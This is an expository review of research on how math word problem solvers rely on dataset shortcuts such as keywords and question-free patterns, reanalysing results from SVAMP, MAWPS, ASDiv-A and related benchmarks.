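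The full solvers, all trained from scratch, lost more than half their accuracy. Graph2Tree fell from 83.7% to 35.6% on MAWPS and from 77.4% to 33.5% on ASDiv-A, and GTS fell by about as much. For the problem about Tim's and Mike's books, one prediction changed from 5 + 7 to 5 × 7. Human evaluators judged that about 14% of the edited problems, including some that Kumar and colleagues had paraphrased instead, no longer had the original equation, but that is too few to explain a drop of more than 40 points. The added phrases could explain some of the drop, because words that are rare in the training problems may confuse a solver wherever they appear.

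A solver can depend on order without understanding it. If the question always comes last in its training problems, the solver can learn to rely on that position and then fail when a harmless change moves the question. Using vectors from BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, reduced the loss of accuracy from reordering, and Graph2Tree then solved 65.6% of the reordered MAWPS problems. The full solvers may therefore use both word associations and information about order, but neither experiment measures how much each contributes.

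### Attention on a single word

Patel and colleagues trained the version of the constrained model with RoBERTa vectors on all of ASDiv-A and examined its attention weights to learn which words it relies on. The model usually attended to one word. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, and the task is to find the number of letters. The model gives "every" the full attention weight of 1 and correctly outputs 3 × 8.

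Patel and colleagues then changed the problem so that it needed division. John still delivers 3 letters at every house, but he delivers 24 letters in all, and the question is how many houses he visits. The solution is 24 / 3, or 8 houses. The model still attends to "every" and outputs 3 × 24, or 72 houses.

"Every" carries useful information because it marks 3 as a rate, the number of letters per house. Multiplying a rate by the number of houses gives the total, while dividing the total by the rate gives the number of houses. The word therefore narrows the choice to two operations, but choosing between them requires the rest of the problem. If "every" appears more often with multiplication than with division in the training data, a model that relies on it alone will always multiply and get the division problems wrong.

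The paper contains ten such pairs of problems, and the model gets the first of each pair right and the second wrong. In seven of the ten errors, it chooses the wrong operation. In two, it correctly subtracts but reverses the numbers, as with Joey's pens. In the remaining one, it doesn't finish the calculation. Jack buys 5 radios, of which 2 work, and the question asks how many more are broken than working. The model stops at 5 - 2, the number of broken radios, without subtracting the 2 working ones. Since Patel and colleagues picked the pairs as illustrations, these counts do not show how common each kind of error is.

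Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain what a network does. In an ordinary Seq2Seq solver, the vector for "every" also contains information about neighbouring words, so a large weight on it does not show that the word itself mattered. Patel and colleagues, citing work by Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, argue that the weights are reliable for the constrained model because each of its vectors describes only one word.

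That deals with neighbouring words, but words with no attention can still influence the choice of operation because the decoder's starting state is the average of all the words. The letters example doesn't rule this out, since the changed problem keeps "letters" and "house" as well as "every". A more direct test would be to reword only the phrase with "every" and check whether the model stops multiplying.

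One of the other pairs comes closer to such a test. In the first version, a box holds 10 apples, 6 red and the rest green, and the model correctly subtracts to find the number of green ones. The second version drops "the rest" and adds that each apple is either red or green. The solution is still 10 - 6, but the model now divides and gets 1.67 green apples. The wording alone changed the operation, although removing "rest" could have caused this as easily as adding "each".

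### Measuring the link between words and operations in the data

Roy and Roth measured such associations in the problems themselves, without relying on any solver's attention weights. For each word w that occurs near a number, they considered how often the number goes with each operation o in the solution. They then calculated the entropy of this distribution, which measures how uncertain the operation remains once the word is known:

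H(w) = -Σ P(o | w) log P(o | w)

Suppose a word occurs near ten numbers, nine in subtractions and one in an addition. The probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and with logarithms to base 2 the entropy is

-(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47

A word that occurs only with subtraction has an entropy of 0. An even split between addition and subtraction gives 1, and an even split among all four operations gives 2. The lower the entropy, the better a solver can predict the operation from that word alone.

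Roy and Roth averaged this entropy over all numbers and the words near them, and got 0.34 for AllArith. They do not state the base of the logarithm. In base 2, an entropy of 0.34 corresponds to a word that appears with one operation about 94% of the time and another 6%. With natural logarithms, the split would be about 89% to 11%. Either way, a typical word near a number is strong evidence about the operation.

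Some of this predictability comes from small samples. A word that occurs near only one number in the whole set has an entropy of 0 by definition, and a set of 831 problems must contain many rare words. Comparing sets is therefore safer than interpreting a single value.

Roy and Roth raised the average to 0.54 by adding 661 problems that crowd workers had edited as little as possible so that a different operation solved them. The edited problems alone scored 0.32, slightly lower than AllArith. They are just as predictable from single words, but many of the words now indicate the opposite operation.

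The ten-number example shows how two predictable sets can make a less predictable one. Suppose each of the ten problems gets an edited twin that keeps the word but swaps addition and subtraction. Among the twins, the word occurs nine times with addition and once with subtraction, so its entropy is again 0.47. In the combined set, it occurs ten times with each operation, so its entropy is 1. The real average rose much less, partly because there were fewer edited problems than originals and partly because the workers sometimes had to change the informative words. In base 2, an entropy of 0.54 corresponds to a split of about 88 to 12, so single words remain good predictors even in the combined set.

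### The verb "give"

Roy and Roth found that the verb "give" appears only in subtraction problems in AllArith. Under cross-validation, the test problems had the same bias as the training problems, so a solver that learned to subtract whenever a problem contained "give" got every such problem right. They give a pair of counterexamples in which Adam starts with 70 marbles. In one, Adam gives 27 to Sam, and in the other, Sam gives 27 to Adam. Adam ends up with 70 - 27 marbles in the first and 70 + 27 in the second. Both problems contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order would have to fail on one of them.

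The solvers that Roy and Roth tested received information about sentence structure, but three of the four still failed on one of a pair of marble problems. After training on AllArith, KAZB, LCA++ and UnitDep all solved the version in which Adam gives marbles away and missed the one in which he receives them. After training on the combined set, which includes edited problems, LCA++ and UnitDep still solved only the first version, while KAZB solved only the second. One pair of problems is weak evidence, but it suggests that balanced data can make a shortcut less effective without teaching a solver what to use instead.

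The solver with handwritten rules got both versions right after either kind of training. It puts verbs into classes, so that "has" marks possession and "gave" marks a loss for the subject of the sentence. It then subtracts if Adam, the owner of the first number, is the giver and adds if he is the receiver. In these two sentences, only the order of the names shows who gave and who received, and the constrained model discards that order.

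### Keywords in the classroom

Children use a similar shortcut. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reviews how education researchers describe it. In most accounts, a student first builds a situation model, a mental picture of what happens in the story, and then turns that picture into mathematics. Some students skip the picture and turn the numbers and keywords straight into an equation, which researchers call direct translation. The paper traces this term to studies from 1966 and 1992.

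According to Strohmaier and colleagues, direct translation often succeeds on standard problems, which need only a simple calculation with the given numbers, but fails when the solution depends on the real situation. In their example, Steve buys 4 planks of 2.5 metres and wants planks of 1 metre. Dividing the total length by 1 gives 10, but he can get only 8, 2 from each plank, because two leftover half-metres do not make a usable plank. The same calculation would work for water, since 4 containers of 2.5 litres can fill 10 one-litre bottles.

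The letters and marbles problems show that keywords can also mislead on standard problems, where real-world details don't complicate the calculation, because "every" and "give" each fit more than one operation. A child who practises on exercises like those in MAWPS and ASDiv may encounter many of the same associations between words and operations as a solver trained on those sets, and may get good marks by relying on them.

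A child who takes the shortcut may still be able to picture Sam handing marbles to Adam when a problem calls for it, but the constrained model cannot tell the giver from the receiver. The model also learns its associations only from equations, while a child may have heard from a teacher that "altogether" means adding.

Many such keywords are in the question, as in "how many altogether" or "how many are left". The constrained model receives the words of the question and the body in one bag, and Patel and colleagues do not separate their effects. Its 77.9% on MAWPS therefore does not show how well a solver could do with only the story and its numbers.

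## Solving problems after the question has been removed

Patel and colleagues tested how well solvers do with only a problem's story and numbers. They used five-fold cross-validation on MAWPS and ASDiv-A, as in their other experiments. Each solver trained on whole problems but was tested on problems with the question deleted, so it had to produce an expression from the story alone. The expression counted as correct if it gave the answer to the deleted question.

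In the pens problem, a solver that outputs 8 - 3 gets credit because the deleted question was about Jack's pens. If the question had been about Mary's pens, the same output would be wrong.

Studies of language inference usually remove part of the input from the training data as well. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the standard method, which is to reduce all training and test items to one part of the input, then train a new model from scratch and test it. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier this way on hypotheses alone. Its score measures how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, but it does not show what a model trained on both sentences would do.

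The word problem solvers were trained with the questions included, so nothing forced them to learn to solve problems without them. Patel and colleagues therefore draw a stronger conclusion than the standard method allows. They take their results to show that the problem bodies contain patterns that predict the solution, and to suggest that the best solvers exploit those patterns.

### Accuracy without the question

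All three solvers used RoBERTa vectors. Their execution accuracies, in percent, were:

| Solver | MAWPS, whole problems | MAWPS, bodies only | ASDiv-A, whole problems | ASDiv-A, bodies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 86.7 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 58.7 |
| GTS | 88.5 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 60.7 |
| Graph2Tree | 88.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 64.4 |

Without the question, the solvers keep 86% to 89% of their accuracy on MAWPS and 75% to 78% on ASDiv-A. A Transformer with RoBERTa vectors keeps even more: its accuracy falls from 87.1% to 79.4% on MAWPS and from 77.7% to 64.4% on ASDiv-A.

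Near-duplicates are far more common in MAWPS than in ASDiv-A, which probably explains part of the difference between the two sets. If a model can use the body alone to match a test problem to its near-duplicate in the training folds, the question adds little.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from missing numbers rather than from not knowing what the question asks. In the problem about John's letters, the sentence that asks for the number of letters also gives the number of houses, which every solver needs. Patel and colleagues do not report how many problems have a number in the question.

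The effect also appears in Chinese. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Math Word Problems Benchmark for Mitigating Solving Bias*, deleted the questions from Math23K and from 2,907 problems they had collected from an education website. Five solvers scored 55% to 69% on Math23K without the question, compared with 68% to 83% with it. On the newly collected problems, they scored 42% to 55% without the question and 62% to 73% with it. Yang and colleagues do not specify whether the training problems kept their questions, so their experiment may follow either protocol.

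### Easy and Hard problems

Patel and colleagues then divided the test problems into two groups for each solver. Problems that the solver got right without the question are Easy, and the rest are Hard. They gave the solver the whole problems and compared its accuracy, in percent, on the two groups:

| Solver | MAWPS, Easy | MAWPS, Hard | MAWPS, gap | ASDiv-A, Easy | ASDiv-A, Hard | ASDiv-A, gap |
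|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 86.8 | 86.7 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 56.1 | 35.2 |
| GTS | 92.6 | 71.7 | 20.9 | 91.6 | 65.3 | 26.3 |
| Graph2Tree | 93.4 | 71.0 | 22.4 | 92.8 | 63.3 | 29.5 |

For Graph2Tree on ASDiv-A, 64.4% of the problems are Easy and 35.6% are Hard. Its overall accuracy is therefore

0.644 × 92.8 + 0.356 × 63.3 = 59.8 + 22.5 = 82.3

which matches the reported 82.2% apart from rounding. Easy problems supply 59.8 of the 82.3 points, or nearly three quarters of the correct answers. Patel and colleagues conclude that the solvers owe most of their success to Easy problems and that researchers have overestimated their ability.

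Easy problems account for 73% of Graph2Tree's correct answers, but this is less damaging than it sounds because they make up 64.4% of all the problems. They would account for that same share of correct answers if the model were equally accurate on Easy problems and the rest.

The same figures also show how often the question made a difference. As percentages of all ASDiv-A problems, Graph2Tree's results were:

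| | Right with the question | Wrong with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the question (Easy) | 59.8 | 4.6 |
| Wrong without the question (Hard) | 22.5 | 13.1 |

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, counts results in a similar way and recommends reporting losses as well as gains. Here, Graph2Tree solved 22.5% of the problems only with the question and 4.6% only without it. The difference is the 18 points it loses when the question is removed.

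The Hard problems are those Graph2Tree got wrong when given only the body. It solved 63.3% of them when also given the question, so it must use the question in at least some problems.

A model may still use the question in a shallow way, for instance by adding whenever it contains "altogether". Feng and colleagues found a comparable shortcut in SNLI. A classifier that received only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the classifier solved 15% of the problems that it could not solve from the hypothesis alone. In one item, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the added noun was "camera". The classifier correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling. A camera does not rule out crying, so solving a Hard problem does not prove understanding either.

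Seq2Seq's results on MAWPS are harder to explain. It scores almost the same on Easy and Hard problems, as if they had been divided at random. Its accuracies imply that adding the question changed about 20% of its answers from wrong to right and about 10% from right to wrong. Some problems are simpler than others with or without the question, so Seq2Seq should have scored at least slightly higher on the Easy ones. On ASDiv-A, it scores 35 points higher on Easy problems than on Hard ones. Patel and colleagues do not comment on the MAWPS result, and their figures may contain an error. If the figures are correct, Seq2Seq's success on a MAWPS problem without the question does not help predict whether it will solve the problem with the question.

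### Why the body is often enough

The writer of a word problem usually writes the story with a question in mind. If a character gives things away, the question is usually how many are left. If the story includes a price and a number of items, the question is usually what the total cost is. Most sets include only one question for each story, so a solver can learn to choose the template from the kind of story. After that, using the question can improve its training score only on the few problems that break the pattern.

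It is easy to write other questions for the same story. In one of Yang and colleagues' problems, a science park had 892 tourists in the morning, 255 left at noon, and 304 arrived in the afternoon. The original question asks how many tourists were in the park after these changes, which requires (892 - 255) + 304. Their annotators wrote six more questions for this story. One asks how many tourists remained at noon, which is 892 - 255, and another asks how many more arrived in the afternoon than left at noon, which is 304 - 255. Training a solver only on the original question does not teach it to connect this kind of story with any of the other six solutions.

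Liang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Don't be Blind to Questions*, give an example of a solver, MWP-BERT, giving the same answer to different questions. In the problem, Mr. Wang cycles to school at 16 kilometers per hour, which takes 0.2 hours, and he walks at 4 kilometers per hour. MWP-BERT correctly produced (16 × 0.2) / 4 when it was asked how long the walk takes. It produced the same expression when it was asked how far away the school is, which was wrong because the distance is only 16 × 0.2.

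Liang and colleagues suggest that the design of such solvers contributes to this. A decoder like the one in GTS starts from the average of all the word vectors in the problem. The body is usually longer than the question, so it influences this average more. Liang and colleagues tried starting the decoder from the average of only the question's word vectors, while still letting it attend to the whole problem.

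This change made almost no difference by itself. Accuracy went from 85.1% to 85.0% on Math23K and from 65.3% to 65.2% on SVAMP. It helped only when combined with a training method that penalized the solver if distorting the question's vectors hardly affected its output. Together they gave 85.5% on Math23K and 69.1% on SVAMP. The average may therefore play some part, but the training data and objective seem to matter more.

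### The highest possible score without the question

A solver is question-blind if its output depends only on the body of the problem. The more often similar bodies come with questions that need different templates, the lower the score it can reach.

Suppose that two bodies have the same pattern if they differ only in names, objects and numbers, and that the solver gives the same template to every body with a given pattern. Let P(b) be the share of test problems with pattern b, and let P(t | b) be the share of those problems whose template is t. For each pattern, the solver does best by always choosing the commonest template. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed

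ceiling = Σ P(b) × max P(t | b)

where the sum is over all patterns b and the maximum is over all templates t.

Suppose 90% of the problems with the pattern "had a, gave away b" ask how many are left (a - b), and 10% ask how many times as many the person had as he gave away (a / b). A solver that never sees the question and always answers a - b gets 90% right.

Now suppose that this pattern makes up 60% of a test set. The other 40% of the problems have the pattern "had a, bought b more", where 70% of the questions ask for the total and the rest ask for a / b. The ceiling for the whole set is

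0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82

A model that always chose a - b, without reading the body or the question, would score 54% on this set. Using the body could add up to 28 points, and using the question could add at most another 18.

The ceiling falls sharply, to 50%, if every story also gets the question it lacked. Each "gave away" story then appears twice, once with a - b as its solution and once with a / b. Each template solves half the problems with this pattern, so the solver can get only 50% of them right. The same is true of the other pattern. With k questions for each story, all with different answers, the ceiling would be 1/k.

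If no two stories in a test set share a pattern and each has only one question, a solver that never sees the questions could still score 100%, although it would have to learn the right template for each story from other stories in the training data. A question-removed score of 64.4% or 77.7% is therefore one solver's result rather than a ceiling, and a better solver might score higher.

Yang and colleagues built a test set that limits how well a solver can score without the question. Their annotators wrote more questions for the collected stories, each with a different expression as its solution, which turned 200 test stories into 685 problems. A solver that can't see the question gives one answer per story, so it can get at most 200 of the 685 problems right, or 29.2%, unless two questions about a story happen to have the same numerical answer. Without the questions, the five solvers scored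 20.1% to 25.1%. On SVAMP, which also has several questions for many of its stories, the solvers that Patel and colleagues tested scored about 30% or less without the question.

One of the five, Bert2Tree, combines the GTS decoder with BERT. Without questions, it scored 55.0% on the 200 original test problems and 22.5% on the expanded set. Yang and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that their expanded set forces solvers to be less biased. However, 22.5% of the 685 expanded problems is 154, and since at most one problem per story can be correct, the solver correctly answered one question for about 154 of the 200 stories. That is 77% of the stories, compared with 55% when each had only one question. The score fell because there were more questions per story, so the drop does not show whether the solver had stopped relying on the body.

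After training on the expanded set, the five solvers scored 52.5% to 78.1% on its test problems with the questions included. No solver could exceed about 29% without using the questions, so all five must have used them.

A low ceiling on accuracy without the question rules out only shortcuts that use the body alone. Feng and colleagues showed this with an artificial version of SNLI. They made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis then appears equally often with each label, so a model that receives only the hypothesis cannot do better than chance, but one that also receives the premise can score 100% by copying the label from it.

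### What the test can prove about solvers

A person who hears that Jack had 8 pens and gave away 3 might guess that the missing question is how many are left. This seems sensible, so a solver that gets credit for the same guess hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested whether language models can make such guesses. They gave four models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and in 11 of 12 tests the models did better than always choosing the most frequent option.

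Balepur and colleagues then had the models write the missing question and answer it. They looked more closely at the questions LLaMA-2 wrote for one test set, ARC. Among 43 cases where it chose the correct option and its question was answerable, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the originals. The researchers conclude that the models can sometimes recover the question, but that this cannot explain all of their success. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models answering without the question. It also found strategies, such as recalling facts and eliminating options, that are more legitimate than relying on shallow cues.

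The word problem solvers could neither state a guess at the question nor object that it was missing. Even a sensible guess can be wrong, because the same problem body allows many questions. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bicycle that travels at 20 feet per minute. The original question asked for its speed in inches per second, but it might have asked how far the bicycle goes in an hour or how long it takes to cover a mile. The best response to the statement alone is to ask what the person wants to know. The possibility of a sensible guess is therefore a better defense of the solvers than of the test sets, because if guessing the usual question solves most of the problems, a high score does not show that a solver would notice an unusual one.

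Most of the problems also have few possible answers. Two numbers and one operator allow only six expressions: a + b, a - b, b - a, a × b, a / b and b / a. For 8 and 3, only three of these give a positive whole number, so a random choice among those three would be right about a third of the time. Patel and colleagues sorted 1,004 of the ASDiv-A problems by type, and 36% were subtraction, the largest group. The majority template baseline of 21.2% may therefore understate what a solver could achieve with very little information. But even a baseline of 36% would be far below Graph2Tree's 64.4%. The rest of Graph2Tree's accuracy has to come from the words of the body or from resemblances to training problems.

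The small number of possible expressions also makes the Easy and Hard groups difficult to compare. With the question included, Graph2Tree solved 93.3% of the ASDiv-A problems with two numbers, 59.0% of those with three and 47.5% of those with four. These figures and its overall accuracy imply that about seven in ten ASDiv-A problems have only two numbers. Problems with three numbers are harder even with the question, and deleting it should lower accuracy more because the question often determines which numbers matter. Part of the gap between Easy and Hard may therefore come from how many numbers the problems contain. Patel and colleagues do not break down the question-removed results by how many numbers a problem has.

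The solver's own success also defines which problems are Easy, so a gap between Easy problems and the rest is not enough to show that the solver relies on the body. Suppose a solver always used the question properly, and researchers tested it on problems with a random sentence missing. It would probably still solve more of the simple, familiar problems than of the others. If the researchers labeled the problems it solved Easy and tested it again on the complete text, it would do better on them than on the rest, even though it had never ignored a question.

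Gururangan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by dividing the items with a separate classifier, so the models they tested did not sort their own test sets and all faced the same Hard items. Each word problem solver, however, has its own Hard group, so GTS's 65.3% on its Hard problems does not show that it uses questions better than Graph2Tree, which scored 63.3% on a different set. A separate classifier would still leave differences in difficulty. The count of Easy problems does not depend on comparing the groups, and Graph2Tree still solves 59.8% of the ASDiv-A problems both with and without the question.

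Deleting the question also gives the solver unfamiliar text, since every problem in training ended with a question. Its output might therefore differ from what it would produce if it received the question and ignored it. This weakens the inference from the solver's behavior on bodies to its behavior on whole problems. It does not weaken the finding that the body often suffices, because unfamiliar input seems more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it, and a solver retrained on bodies alone might well score higher. The standard recipe has the opposite trade-off, since it makes the shortened input familiar but forces the model to learn from that input alone.

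Some evidence suggests that these solvers tolerate missing text well. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) tested a solver trained on MAWPS by removing words one at a time and checking whether the answer was still correct. In most cases, the solver made its first mistake only after more than half the words were gone, and by then the problems made no sense to people. The procedure used the solver's confidence to decide how much each word mattered, so the result shows tolerance for the loss of carefully chosen words. Deleting a whole question could be more disruptive.

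The largest gap in the argument is that what a solver can do without the question may differ from what it does with the question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) investigated this for language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose items that a simple model had solved, in many cases from the hypothesis alone, and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the edited premise puts her on an ox in the Sahara.

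A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept the old label. A RoBERTa model trained on complete SNLI items gave the correct new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change, but in only 42% of cases for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger call baselines like the hypothesis-only classifier "agnostic warning signs" because these baselines show only that a model might ignore the context.

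The equivalent test for word problems is to keep the body and change the question. Yang and colleagues' results allow this comparison for Bert2Tree, which was trained on 2,507 stories with one question each. When given both the body and the question, it solved 73.0% of the 200 original test problems but only 34.9% of the full set of 685, which adds problems with changed questions. These percentages correspond to about 146 and 239 correct answers, so it solved about 93 of the 485 added problems, or 19%.

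Some of the added questions, such as those asking for the ratio of tourists who came to tourists who left, may have been rare in Bert2Tree's training data, so it didn't necessarily ignore the question every time it failed. After training on the expanded set, which pairs each story with several questions, Bert2Tree solved about 79% of the added problems. The expanded set had 8,895 training problems instead of 2,507, but the extra problems raised accuracy on the original test problems by only 2.5 points, to 75.5%. The network was able to use the question all along, but training on one question per story had rarely required it.

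## Small edits to problems that expose the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues exposed Bert2Tree's shortcuts by writing new questions for old stories, but researchers can edit any part of a problem. They take an existing problem, called the seed problem, and make a small edit to produce a variant. If the edit changes the solution, a solver that relies on a shortcut will probably repeat the old solution. If the edit leaves the solution unchanged, a solver that depends on familiar wording may still change its answer.

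### Reversing one operation

Roy and Roth had crowd workers make edits of the first kind. They took the solution of each problem in AllArith and replaced one operation with its inverse, swapping addition with subtraction or multiplication with division. For example, (10 - 2) / 4 became (10 + 2) / 4 and (10 - 2) × 4. They never exchanged addition for multiplication, because there might be no easy way to edit the story to match. They kept only expressions with a value above 1.

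The workers saw the original problem next to a new expression and had to change the text as little as possible so that the expression solved it. They could not add or remove numbers. Roy and Roth discarded edited problems that did not match the expression or differed too much from the original. This left 661 variants, which they call Perturb. Perturb and the 831 problems of AllArith together form Aggregate, a set of 1,492 problems.

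They tested four solvers: KAZB, LCA++, UnitDep and their own solver with handwritten rules. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Solver | AllArith, cross-validated | Trained on AllArith, tested on Perturb | Aggregate, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAZB | 72.0 | 24.2 | 54.6 |
| LCA++ | 78.3 | 43.6 | 65.2 |
| UnitDep | 79.7 | 46.3 | 69.9 |
| Handwritten rules | 77.9 | 65.7 | 73.3 |

In the Perturb test, the training data include the seed of every test problem, so the most similar training problem is usually the seed. Each test problem is designed so that its seed's solution is wrong for it. A program that copied the solution of the nearest training problem would therefore get almost every test problem wrong. Near-duplicates lower a solver's score on this test, although they raise it under ordinary cross-validation. The template-matching solver KAZB loses the most, 48 points.

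A solver that knew a one-step problem needed either addition or subtraction, and guessed between them at random, would get half of such problems right. UnitDep's 46.3% is close to that, although Perturb also includes multi-step problems, where guessing does worse.

The solver with handwritten rules loses only 12 points. Its 31 rules cover transfers between people, rates, comparisons, and parts of a whole, which often determine whether to use an operation or its inverse. Roy and Roth designed both the rules and the test, so the test may favor their solver. The result shows that a solver trained on biased problems can handle these edits, but not that a network could learn to do so from the same data.

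Training on seeds and variants together helps less than one would expect from the amount of data. Aggregate is nearly twice the size of AllArith, yet all four solvers score lower on it. In one pair of problems, the first says that Adam has 5 marbles and Sam has 6 more than Adam, and the second says that Adam has 11 marbles, which is 6 more than Sam has. Both ask how many Sam has. After training on Aggregate, LCA++ and UnitDep solved the first, which needs addition, but still missed the second, which contains the word "more" but needs subtraction.

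Because the workers could not add numbers, Perturb does little to test whether a solver can ignore numbers that the solution doesn't need. Roy and Roth attribute 26% of the errors made by the solver with handwritten rules to such numbers, such as the 9 torn cards in a problem about how many baseball cards Sally has left after selling 24 of her 39.

### How Patel and colleagues built SVAMP

SVAMP, short for "Simple Variations on Arithmetic Math word Problems", tests a wider range of edits, including extra numbers. Patel and colleagues took its seed problems from ASDiv-A, which they considered harder and of better quality than MAWPS. They excluded rare types, problems of more than 40 words, and problems that need more than one operation. They divided the rest into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

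Within each group, they used the K-means algorithm to cluster problems with similar RoBERTa vectors, then chose the problem closest to the center of each cluster. This gave 100 seeds covering different kinds of story: 28 for addition, 33 for subtraction, 19 for multiplication and 20 for division.

They defined nine kinds of variation in three categories:

- Question sensitivity: the body stays the same and the question changes. Allan brings two balloons to the park and Jake brings four. The seed asks how many they have, and the variant asks how many more Jake has than Allan. The solution changes from 2 + 4 to 4 - 2.
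- Reasoning ability: the facts change in a way that affects the solution. In the seed, Jack has 142 pencils, gives 31 to Dorothy, and the question asks how many he has now. In the variant, Dorothy has 142 pencils, Jack gives her 31, and the question asks how many she has now. The solution changes from 142 - 31 to 142 + 31.
- Structural invariance: the text changes but the solution should not. The variant adds to Jack's problem that Dorothy had 50 pencils. Jack still has 142 - 31.

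Patel and co-authors wrote the variants with colleagues instead of hiring crowd workers, because the task required familiarity with the variations. The writers could combine edits, so one variant may have both a new question and an irrelevant number. In a trial, every writer edited the same five seed problems, and most of their variants differed only slightly in wording.

Patel and colleagues wrote 1,098 variants and dropped 98 that needed more than two operations, since ASDiv-A has no such problems. An outside volunteer then checked the grammar and logic of the remaining 1,000. These need 1.24 operations on average, almost the same as the 1.23 in ASDiv-A, so the arithmetic is no harder. They also didn't select variants because a particular solver got them wrong, which would have guaranteed low scores.

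### How the solvers of 2021 did on SVAMP

The solvers trained on all 3,591 problems in MAWPS and ASDiv-A before the test on SVAMP. These results are for solvers of 2021, and today's large language models solve most of the set. With RoBERTa vectors, the execution accuracies in percent were:

| Model | ASDiv-A, cross-validated | SVAMP | SVAMP, bodies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority template baseline | 21.2 | 11.7 | |
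| Constrained (bag-of-words) model | 51.2 | 18.3 | |
| Transformer | 77.7 | 38.9 | 25.3 |
| Seq2Seq | 76.9 | 40.3 | 29.2 |
| GTS | 81.2 | 41.0 | 28.6 |
| Graph2Tree | 82.2 | 43.8 | 30.8 |

On SVAMP, the constrained model scores less than 7 points above the baseline, compared with 30 points on ASDiv-A, so associations between single words and operations help little on SVAMP. Without RoBERTa vectors, the Transformer scores 18.4%, about the same as the constrained model, even though it receives the words in order.

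Without the question, Graph2Tree scores 30.8% on SVAMP and 64.4% on ASDiv-A. Patel and colleagues conclude that the question matters more in SVAMP. But Graph2Tree also does poorly on SVAMP when it has the question. Deleting the question lowers its accuracy by 13 points on SVAMP and 18 on ASDiv-A, so it keeps 70% of its accuracy on SVAMP and 78% on ASDiv-A. SVAMP requires the question more often, but Graph2Tree made little use of the question.

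Patel and colleagues also list some simple problems that Graph2Tree got wrong. In one, a mother buys 57 packages of 53 white T-shirts each and 34 trousers, and the question asks only for the number of white T-shirts. Graph2Tree outputs (53 × 57) + 34, using every number. In another, David does 44 push-ups, 9 more than Zachary, and Graph2Tree adds 9 to find Zachary's number, as the word "more" might suggest. When asked how many more boys than girls there are in a school with 34 girls and 841 boys, it outputs 34 - 841, keeping the numbers in the order they appear in the problem.

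### Which edits cause the errors

To find out which variations make SVAMP difficult, Patel and colleagues removed one category of problems at a time and recalculated the best solver's accuracy. Removing the 462 question-sensitivity problems raised accuracy by 13.7 points, from 43.8% to 57.5%. Removing the structural-invariance problems raised it by 4.5 points, while removing the reasoning-ability problems lowered it by 3.3.

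These changes depend on how many problems a category contains as well as how hard they are. The accuracy on the omitted problems is easier to interpret, and it follows from the same figures. Graph2Tree solved 438 of the 1,000 problems. It solved 57.5% of the 538 that remain without the question-sensitivity problems, or about 309. It must therefore have solved about 129 of the 462 omitted problems, which is 28%. The same calculation for each kind of variation gives:

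| Variation | Category | Problems | Implied accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object in the question, different structure | Question sensitivity | 325 | 29 |
| Different object, same structure | Question sensitivity | 69 | 24 |
| Different object, different structure | Question sensitivity | 74 | 28 |
| Add relevant information | Reasoning ability | 264 | 28 |
| Change information | Reasoning ability | 149 | 26 |
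| Invert operation | Reasoning ability | 255 | 74 |
| Change order of objects | Structural invariance | 107 | 25 |
| Change order of phrases | Structural invariance | 152 | 62 |
| Add irrelevant information | Structural invariance | 281 | 26 |

A problem with several edits counts in several rows, so the rows do not isolate the effect of each edit, but accuracy is between 24% and 29% for seven of the nine kinds. The reasoning-ability category looks easy overall only because of the "invert operation" problems, which state the seed's answer and ask for one of the numbers the seed gave. For example, a seed asks how many oranges a man used for 6 glasses of juice at 2 oranges per glass, and its variant asks how many glasses he made with 12 oranges.

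The variant is an ordinary division problem, and Patel and colleagues note that most variants of this kind are almost indistinguishable from problems in ASDiv-A. Edited problems seem to be hard for the solver when they no longer fit the patterns in the training data; editing alone does not make them hard.

One such pattern is that the solution uses every number. Graph2Tree solved 78.3% of the SVAMP problems with two numbers but only 25.4% of those with three, and the same share of those with four. On ASDiv-A, it fell from 93.3% with two numbers to 59.0% with three. The accuracies imply that only about 35% of SVAMP problems have two numbers, compared with about 70% in ASDiv-A. If SVAMP had the same mix as ASDiv-A, Graph2Tree would have scored roughly

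0.7 × 78.3 + 0.3 × 25.4 = 54.8 + 7.6 = 62.4

percent. About half of the 38-point gap between the two sets therefore comes from the larger share of problems with extra numbers, and the other half from lower accuracy on problems with the same count.

Jie, Li and Lu (2022) report in *Learning to Reason Deductively* that 44.5% of SVAMP problems contain a number that the solution does not use, compared with 6.5% in MAWPS. Their solver combines two numbers at a time, adds the result to the list of available numbers, and decides after each step whether to stop. It scored 92.0% on MAWPS but about 47% on SVAMP, where it solved 63.6% of the problems without unused numbers and 27.0% of those with them.

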